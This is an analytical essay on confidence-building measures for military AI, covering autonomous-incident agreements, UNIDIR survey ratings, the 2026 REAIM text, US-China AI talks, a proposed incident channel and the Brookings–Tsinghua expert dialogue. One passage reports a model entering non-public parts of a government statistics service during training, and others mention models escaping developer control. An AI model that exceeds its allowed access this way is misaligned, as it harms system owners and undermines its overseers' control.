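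An older disaster shows how hard it would be to write an accurate report. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the workshop, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew acted on the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis over his own judgment. A report that gave the cause as either "computer error" or "human error" would have been misleading.

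A shared record also needs someone to run it. The workshop proposed a trusted third party with enough staff to check submissions. Romansky suggests an oversight body that might eventually arrange outside audits, and thinks UNIDIR could help set it up. It would probably be unable to punish anyone, and Romansky expects it to start by offering expertise.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The most detailed proposal is Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet foreign forces, provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, and give the two militaries a way to consult, possibly including a hotline. It would not need to be legally binding, but the parties would have to write it down so that each knew what to expect. Its great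 advantage is that other states could see for themselves whether a vessel was following the rules.

Suppose navies A and B patrol waters that both their countries claim. One night, an uncrewed boat from A collides with one from B and sinks. Its satellite link had failed 40 minutes earlier, so nobody at A's headquarters saw what happened.

Most of what the agreement would require comes before the collision. Each navy would tell the other that it had uncrewed boats in the area and name a duty officer whom the other could reach at any hour. Both would program their boats to follow the same rule, such as giving way to a vessel crossing from the right, and to stop after a collision and not fire unless fired upon. These instructions have to be on board when a boat leaves port, because nobody can recall a boat that has lost its communications link.

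The boats might also carry lights or broadcast a radio signal to show that they were running autonomously. Horowitz and Scharre see a risk in this because "levels of autonomy" are vague and even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. If B's officers trusted a signal but misread it, they might be worse off than with no signal.

After the collision, the duty officers have to talk. The Vienna Document has a procedure for hazardous military incidents, which Miotto proposes extending to AI, though not to warships. The state whose forces are involved informs the others, and any affected state can ask for clarification. If the two navies followed this procedure, A would report where its boat was, what type it was and whether it was armed. B will also want to know whether anyone ordered the manoeuvre, and A can't say until it has searched its records. The agreement should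 therefore allow A to answer "we don't know yet" and require it to call back at a fixed time.

Over the following days the navies compare tracks. B's radar shows that its own boat was crossing from the right and that A's boat did not turn, so B knows that A's boat broke the rule, but not why. A says that the boat's sensors lose small vessels in heavy rain. If A told B about this weakness a year earlier, and it was raining that night, the explanation is fairly credible. If A first mentions it now, B has little more than A's word. A navy could still disclose the weakness, wait for rain and ram a boat deliberately, so B would also want to know how often similar incidents had happened before.

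The agreement would also need a clause about the wreck, because B could raise A's boat and take it apart, causing a second dispute. Horowitz and Scharre point to maritime prize law, the old rules on which ships a warship could attack, how ships identified themselves and when captors could seize a cargo. Two modern navies could likewise agree who may recover a damaged boat and how soon they must return it.

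Whether the navies would keep to these rules depends on what they want. Horowitz and Scharre compare a good rule to driving on the right, which people do because they would otherwise crash. The comparison works if both navies want to keep their boats. But if B wants A out of the area, it can keep sending boats across the path of A's boats, knowing they will always give way. In the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. The rules for uncrewed boats could break down in a similar way if a navy that obeyed them gradually lost control of the waters it was patrolling.

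Civilian shipping rules do not fill this gap. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The code applies to cargo ships and is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). The IMO hopes to make it mandatory later (Friedman 2026, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*), but even a mandatory code would not cover navies.

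### How states rated the options

At the same workshop, UNIDIR gave delegates a list of ten measures, split into 16 options. The delegates rated each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and on expected positive impact.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
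| Promote unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice and lessons on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise awareness of AI misuse in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
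| Support civilian safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

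The five most acceptable options all scored lower for impact than for acceptability, and the six least acceptable all scored higher for impact. Some of this would happen by chance, because ranking options by acceptability puts those with unusually high acceptability scores at the top. But the pattern also makes sense, because a state can write a national strategy without anyone else's consent, and the strategy does little to reassure a rival. Agreed principles for high-risk uses had the highest expected impact but ranked only eleventh for acceptability, perhaps because they would involve a political commitment.

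Talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate did well on both ratings. Puscas suggests this is because they deal with high-risk uses but commit states only to talking. Delegates preferred paying to train other countries' legal reviewers over publishing their own review methods. Puscas thinks the code of conduct may have lost support among states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons and fear a code would weaken their case. New bodies came last, partly because small delegations struggle to staff them, although some respondents rated a new forum highly.

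The survey is weak evidence of what states will do. The delegates came from all the UN's regional groups, but Puscas's account of the results does not give the number of respondents. It also does not name their states, because the workshop's rules protected the speakers, so readers cannot tell whether the United States, China or Russia took part. Of the 32 averages, 28 are 3.0 or higher, and if the group was small, one or two delegates could have caused many of the differences between them. Puscas warns that more participants might have produced different results. Delegates could also call a measure acceptable in a closed workshop without committing their governments to it.

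UNIDIR's list also had no separate options for notice of deployments, site visits, incident reports or an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, though the code of conduct option could have included "rules of the road". Delegates therefore did not rate several of the measures that would give a rival something to check.

### What the 2026 REAIM text took up

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, also produced a list of confidence-building measures. Paragraph 23 of its *Pathways to Action* invites states and others to undertake them "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". The list's four parts cover information sharing, joint activities, visits and crisis communication. Some of the other proposals appear elsewhere in the document in a weaker form.

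| Proposal | What the *Pathways to Action* did with it |
|---|---|
| National policies and legal-review methods | Adopted, where consistent with national security |
| Table-top exercises | Adopted, along with seminars and workshops |
| Site visits | Softened to "exploring opportunities" for visits to facilities or centres of excellence |
| Hotlines | Softened to "considering" crisis-communication arrangements |
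| Shared glossary | Softened to "shared understandings" of what AI does in military applications |
| Testing standards | Turned into advice to each state on its own testing |
| Incident reports | Turned into record-keeping at national level |
| Directory of contacts | Moved to a paragraph on building capacity, including in developing countries |
| Notice of exercises or deployments | Dropped |
| Demonstrations of new weapons | Dropped |
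| Autonomous-incidents agreement, markings and off-limits zones | Dropped |

The change to incident reports matters most. The *Pathways to Action* recommends "mechanisms for incident reporting" as part of the audit trail that a state keeps on its own systems. Such a record helps a ministry learn from its mistakes, and paragraph 23 encourages states to exchange "lessons learned". But when a drone enters a neighbouring state's airspace, that state needs to know the same day, and the text contains no recommendation that the drone's owner notify it.

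The stated aim of paragraph 23 is to reduce the risks of misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. However, it most strongly encourages states to exchange documents and hold seminars, which would do little to help two navies after a collision. Crisis communication would help them, but states need only consider it. The paragraph does not explicitly mention military talks on escalation, which UNIDIR's respondents had rated well on both counts, though a table-top exercise between rival officers could serve the same purpose.

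These omissions are only weak evidence that states reject the stronger measures. REAIM brings together governments, companies and academics from many countries, most of which will never operate a drone boat in the same disputed waters as a rival. The navies that meet in such waters are more likely to produce the rules for those encounters. In February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, a serving Chinese officer, called for confidence-building measures between China and the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 naval agreement as an example.

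## Confidential talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have acknowledged two official sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their leaders have also discussed AI at summits. No outsider has a transcript of these meetings. After each one, the governments publish separate readouts, officials answer some questions from journalists, and analysts compare the accounts.

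Comparing the two governments' accounts is useful because each government writes for its own audience and leaves out different things. If both publish the same commitment, neither can easily deny it later. If only one does, the other may have agreed in private, or it may have said something vaguer that the first made more specific. The wording also matters, since "the two sides agreed" describes a joint decision and "Xi said" only Xi's opinion.

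### Geneva, May 2024

At their summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

The two delegations were poorly matched. Brookings reports that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the Chinese lead as the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists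 China's science ministry, economic planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry in supporting roles. All four are civilian bodies, although Brookings describes military applications as the focus of the meeting. The Chinese diplomats could probably have referred a technical question, such as how their navy tests an autonomous boat, to Beijing, but they were unlikely to be able to answer it themselves.

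The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to its earlier climate dialogues with the United States, which were partly technical and partly meant to steady the wider relationship. The United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. A meeting that produced no technical result could therefore disappoint the United States but still satisfy China. China would also have a reason to suspend such talks when relations worsened, in keeping with its habit of treating contact as a reward.

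The readouts reflected the mismatch. The White House mentioned its concern about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both called the exchange constructive, but they issued no joint statement, and outsiders found out almost nothing about what either side had learned.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

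On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House readout, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout contained the same commitment. Both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Society calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the 2026 talks.

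The United States and China negotiated in private, but the American aim was known. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva meeting, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. China did not do so in Geneva, but Xi did six months later in a meeting with President Biden, who had about two months left in office. Perhaps only the leaders had the authority to make the commitment. Beijing may also have saved the concession for a summit, where it would do more to improve relations.

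"The decision to use" covers only a leader's order to launch. It leaves out the early-warning software that alerts the leader to an attack and the system that ranks possible responses. Suppose an AI system reports 40 incoming missiles with 97% confidence, and a president has eight minutes to respond. A person still makes the decision, so the government has kept its commitment, but that person has little information apart from the system's report. The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France also covered actions critical to "informing" such decisions, so the United States accepted less from China than it had already promised alongside its allies.

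The sentence is also little evidence of what China plans to do. A government that intended to automate parts of its nuclear command could have agreed to it, and no one can inspect compliance. Lonergan notes that China had also warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and adds that Beijing sees AI partly as a risk to the Communist Party's security. That worry gives the Party a reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons regardless of the US position.

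Still, the statement has one advantage over everything the two governments have announced since, because both published the same wording about a military use of AI. American and Chinese officials can quote it to object to a new system, whether it is their own government's or the other's.

According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva talks that preceded the statement nor the State Department post behind them survived the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject.

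### A new dialogue in 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* for the state-owned China Daily. This time the United States put the Treasury in charge. Before the first session, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that the two sides would probably not solve any major problems and would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

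Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in September at the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The American side proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would also notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. The ministry's account, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), briefly mentions AI alongside tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

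The negotiators seem to have postponed most of the substantive discussion. Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November (玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss").

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The governments instead published parallel paragraphs, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. Both texts announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, so the two governments clearly agree on those points. The White House promised the next exchange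 "by November", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said "in November".

The texts also give the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text, published a day later, used "AI" throughout the passage. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about American accounts of what China has agreed to.

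The AI paragraphs do not mention armed forces. China's foreign ministry announced separately that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The militaries therefore have their own process, and neither government has explained how it relates to the AI dialogue.

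### Shenzhen and the missing sentence

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release and on keeping the technology subject to human judgement, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

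Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's readout, republished as Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI risk. In it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". According to the readout, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The readout contains nothing about military AI.

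The next day, Bessent described a much more specific result on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives three versions of it from the interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, both sides agree that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

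These promises differ. Suppose an officer approves an operation at six in the morning, and over the next hour a swarm of drones selects and strikes 300 targets without further human approval. This would break the first promise but not the third. It would break the second only if "action" meant each strike rather than the whole operation. The third promise requires almost nothing, because no government is likely to let software start a war without a person giving the order. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

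| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What both published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions | That the talks were constructive |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | The full commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel | Both commitments, under different names |
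| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in major military actions | Xi: AI should stay under human control | Only the general idea of human control |

Xi's statement and Bessent's may concern different dangers. In Chinese discussions of AI, "human control" often refers to controlling advanced models that might escape their developers, and Yuyuan Tantian lists models running out of control among the main subjects for the dialogue. Xi could have meant that, while Bessent heard a promise about weapons. Xi could also have agreed to exactly what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it.

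An example with invented figures illustrates how much China's silence should count. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 50% chance that Xi agreed to a sentence about military operations. If Xi did agree, there was a 90% chance that Bessent would announce it. If Xi made only a general remark, there was a 30% chance that Bessent would make the same claim. Bessent's claim then raises the probability of a real agreement to 75%. Suppose also that there was a 40% chance that China would leave a real agreement out of its readout, and that it would certainly not have mentioned one if none existed. China's silence then lowers the probability to about 55%, close to the outsider's initial estimate.

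The White House knows what Xi said at the meeting, so the lack of a published Chinese text matters less to the American president than to everyone else. Chinese officers have no such text telling them to keep a person involved. If China later fielded a system that broke the understanding, the United States could cite only an interview with its own Treasury secretary. Other governments can't copy a commitment without knowing its wording. The worst outcome would be American planners relying on a restraint that China had never accepted.

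A private promise can still matter, because Xi may want American presidents to believe him next time. Bessent, a cabinet member, also committed the United States a little by stating on television what his own side had agreed to. But if the understanding is real, both governments could remove the doubt by publishing one sentence, as they did in 2024. Trump and Xi could do so in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

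The separate session due in November may never have taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. With six days left in the month, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") described the session as planned for November. There is no public sign that it was held after that, or that the governments added to the agreement in the first days of December. They could have met quietly, or they could count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange.

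### The incident channel

The published agreement covers the incident channel in one sentence. The governments have not stated who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side must do after an alert. EconoTimes adds only Bessent's remark that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

That remark suggests a narrower channel than the Americans first proposed. Lonergan described the September proposal as covering "AI-related national security incidents", which could include an autonomous boat ramming a frigate. The phrase "an incident involving its models" sounds more like software escaping its developer's control. A collision at sea may fall under the AI channel, the planned military memorandum or neither.

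Even for software, whether the channel worked would depend on the missing details. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. If a model from an American company entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, the company would probably notice first, and it would have to tell the US government before anyone could use the channel. Officials would then have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers might find it themselves and start asking whether it was an attack. An alert would help if it came before they reached a conclusion, but after that it could look like an excuse.

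The threshold for sending an alert is difficult to set. If it is low, each government will send frequent alerts, many of which will expose a weakness in its own systems. If it is high, the governments will not report small intrusions, which most resemble ordinary espionage.

A channel also leads governments to expect a call, which they had no reason to do before September. If one discovers a foreign model in its networks and the promised call has not come, it may treat the silence as evidence of intent, even if the other side thought the incident too minor to report. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Either could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

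Chinese commentators have asked for more than the published text provides. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would make the channel stricter than most confidence-building measures. Yuyuan Tantian's article does not present this idea as a formal Chinese proposal or indicate that the American side has accepted it.

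Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that alerts are also limited because they help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods partly addresses this. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the American and Chinese governments could begin with technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although Chan expects distrust to get in the way.

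### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States has often failed to reach Chinese leaders in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for a week. In April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and senior Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador for many hours. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China refused. Its defense ministry said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

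Faulty equipment did not cause these failures. A common explanation is that Chinese officials wait for the leadership to agree on a position, because anyone who answers the phone earlier might contradict it. The explanation given in 2023 suggests that Beijing also used the refusal to show its anger.

Some calls did get through. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, believed from intelligence reports that China feared an American attack. He called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021. Li took both calls. Beijing did not first have to take a position on a collision or bombing, and Milley was offering reassurance. Failed calls also attract more attention than successful ones, so the known cases probably make the record look worse than it is.

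Unlike a hotline call, an alert sent through the AI channel does not require a discussion, so a duty officer could log the written message and confirm receipt without waiting for the leadership. The two sides could send test messages every week and report minor faults, which would show whether anyone was reading the messages. If China stopped confirming the tests, Washington would find out before a crisis.

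But in each past case the United States was calling and China had to decide whether to answer, so there is little evidence of how either country would handle the harder task of reporting its own failure. If a Chinese model or drone causes an incident, China has to make the call and admit a failure to its main rival before it knows the full facts. The United States would be just as reluctant. A first notice that leaves the cause open would make the call easier for both, as it would after a collision between uncrewed boats.

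### Finance ministries or defence ministries

The strongest argument for leaving the talks with finance officials is that these officials already meet. The New York session was part of the eighth round of economic consultations, and Bessent and He Lifeng both have direct access to their leaders. Tariffs and trade give the two governments a reason to keep meeting even when their armed forces are not in contact. Private companies develop the most advanced models, and economic ministries deal with companies every day. The Geneva channel had more specialised staff on the American side, but it ended with the administration that created it.

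Finance officials cannot, however, answer the questions that matter most for military AI. They do not know what an autonomous submarine will do when it loses contact, and they cannot order a fleet to change its rules. The problem is worse in China, where the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the government in which He is a vice premier. Vice Premier He can take a message to Xi but cannot bind a Chinese admiral to an agreement. Bessent, too, announced an understanding about major military operations, which his department does not control.

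Trade talks are also an unstable setting for the AI dialogue. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future was still open after Shenzhen. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too, for reasons unrelated to AI. Defence talks deal with the right subject, but China has tended to cut them off after an incident.

It makes sense to divide the work according to who has the information. Economic officials can run the exchange on model testing and on software that escapes control, and military officers can deal with encounters between forces through the military memorandum. The AI dialogue still needs at least one person from each defence ministry, because some incidents will look civilian on one side and military on the other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort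 to make stability more durable through working-level contacts and military dialogue, rather than relying on the two leaders alone. So far the leaders and Bessent have provided nearly all the public evidence of progress on AI.

### The "chips for safety" worry

Including AI in trade negotiations also creates the risk of a "chips for safety" exchange, which worries critics in Washington. The United States would loosen its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese cooperation on AI risks. This would be a bad exchange for the Americans, because the chips would stay in Chinese data centres for years, while Beijing could abandon the dialogue at any time. The same officials handle trade and AI, which puts them in a good position to make such a deal. Bessent had also spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he later played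 them down.

The events of November suggest that no such exchange has happened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI risk. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders did not resolve their dispute over chips and export controls. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

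Supporters of the talks can also reply that the United States has no reason to offer concessions for them. China has its own interest in hearing about a runaway American model, and it gives up nothing by receiving an alert. If Beijing demanded chips in return for taking part, Washington could refuse on the grounds that China did not value the channel.

This reply is persuasive for alerts but less so for anything more ambitious. Outsiders cannot see the controls that Washington considers and then drops to protect a summit. China may also demand more in return if the Americans ask for a larger concession, such as access to its testing of military systems. The link could also work in the other direction. Chinese diplomats used the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions, and Beijing could suspend the dialogue over the next round of chip controls.

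## Unofficial dialogues and how their results reach governments

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the American and Chinese governments held one official session on AI. Over the same period, a group of American and Chinese experts held five rounds of talks on military AI without speaking for either government.

Governments tolerate and sometimes encourage such meetings, largely because they can disown the results. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the talks, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability". The Pentagon can ignore an American professor's suggestion that neither country should let software start a cyberattack, but Beijing would take the same suggestion from a serving official as an American offer. This deniability also makes the talks better at producing ideas than at reassuring a rival.

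Experts also have more time than officials. Edelman says officials cannot sit through 100 hours of dialogue or write 50-page studies of every issue. Ryan Hass, another former official in the group, calls the Geneva talks of May 2024 "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. Experts can keep meeting when official contact stops, though politics still affects them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing says American sanctions sometimes made the experts' talks harder.

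### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The group belongs to the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings runs with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Xiao traces the dialogue to a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, where Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round was held that October. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, was worried by talk of an AI arms race while the two countries hardly communicated about the subject. Meserole also believed norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two rivals and then spread, and hoped norms for AI would do the same.

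Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, has led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side, including two retired senior colonels and the director of a military law institute, and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have funded the dialogue. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds up to June 2026.

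Meserole attributes much of the trust within the group to privacy, as the participants published nothing about the talks for the first few years. Dinners and side conversations also helped, because people who already knew each other found it easier to keep talking online.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those on how AI systems fail. They showed each team that the other understood these failures. This weakens one motive for a race to the bottom in testing, but it does not show that either military listens to its experts.

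The group also works through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with simple scenarios about accidents with conventional weapons, disinformation and nuclear use. Schneider left unclear which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own side. Later, when the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. The delegations have also taken turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider says their different choices revealed what each considered most dangerous.

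### Two glossaries and a disputed term

The participants realised early that they used the same words differently. Their terminology group first met by video in August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By April 2024 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams had jointly interpreted 25. Xiao was encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

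The teams chose to publish parallel glossaries instead of a shared one. The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August and has since gained ten terms. Its compilers stress that none of the definitions is official. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

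Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS who worked on the glossary, says the experts wanted to understand why they defined terms differently, and gives "meaningful human control" as an example. The Chinese definition comes from CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| What people must do | Make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons | Confirm at critical points, such as when verifying a target and before a strike |
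| What they must know | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Not specified |
| Testing and training | Both required | Not specified |

Neither the American nor the Chinese definition of meaningful control is stricter in every case. If a ship's captain switches on a gun that then shoots down incoming missiles by itself, the captain may have meaningful control under the American definition, provided that the crew has tested the gun and the captain knows what it will fire at. Under the Chinese definition the captain probably does not, because nobody confirms each target before the gun fires. If software instead sends an officer a list of targets, and the officer approves one every 20 seconds after seeing only a map reference, this seems to satisfy the Chinese definition because a person confirms every strike. But the officer lacks the information that the American definition requires.

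Neither definition binds an army. The Chinese experts point out that the phrase is not an official military term, and the Americans took their definition from a paper by Horowitz and Scharre. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

The gap is wider for autonomous weapons. The American experts use the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Chinese experts quote their government's 2022 position on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which must at least be lethal, operate without any human involvement during their mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that people cannot predict. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition but falls outside China's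 category. If Beijing offered to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, an American official who had not read the list could badly overestimate what the ban would cover.

### What the participants propose

The teams have also published proposals. In the joint paper by Sisson and three other participants, Kahl suggests that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime. He also suggests that they agree on ways to verify calls and messages, so that nobody could fake a crisis call with AI. Sun Chenghao of CISS warns that the human role in such systems is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". His view is closer to the American glossary than to the Chinese one, so the experts do not always divide by nationality.

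Kahl and Xiao disagree about where to start. Kahl favors limited steps that both countries could take without regretting them later, in the hope that these would prepare for a broader dialogue. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable path. If Xiao means that trust must come first, confidence-building measures would arrive too late to help create it. But Xiao also recommends exchanging safety practices in less sensitive areas, so both approaches might begin with similar meetings.

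In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of essays, one by Melanie Sisson and the other by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in the dialogue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) sets out their main proposals.

Sisson and Jiang agree that AI should not attack the other country's nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on these systems or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang would also bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and protect energy, finance and health care.

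Both proposals would still allow a president to order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear communications, because a human would have started it. In the earlier joint paper, Kahl goes further and proposes a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems at all.

The essays differ more in emphasis than in aim. Sisson focuses on who may order an attack, while Jiang worries that the two governments will use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, so he wants a shared definition of meaningful human control. If an American officer switches on a defensive program in March and it responds to an intrusion in June by disabling a Chinese server, whether a human "started" that attack depends on the definition. The two teams had published their own definitions two years before the essays but still had no common one when the essays appeared.

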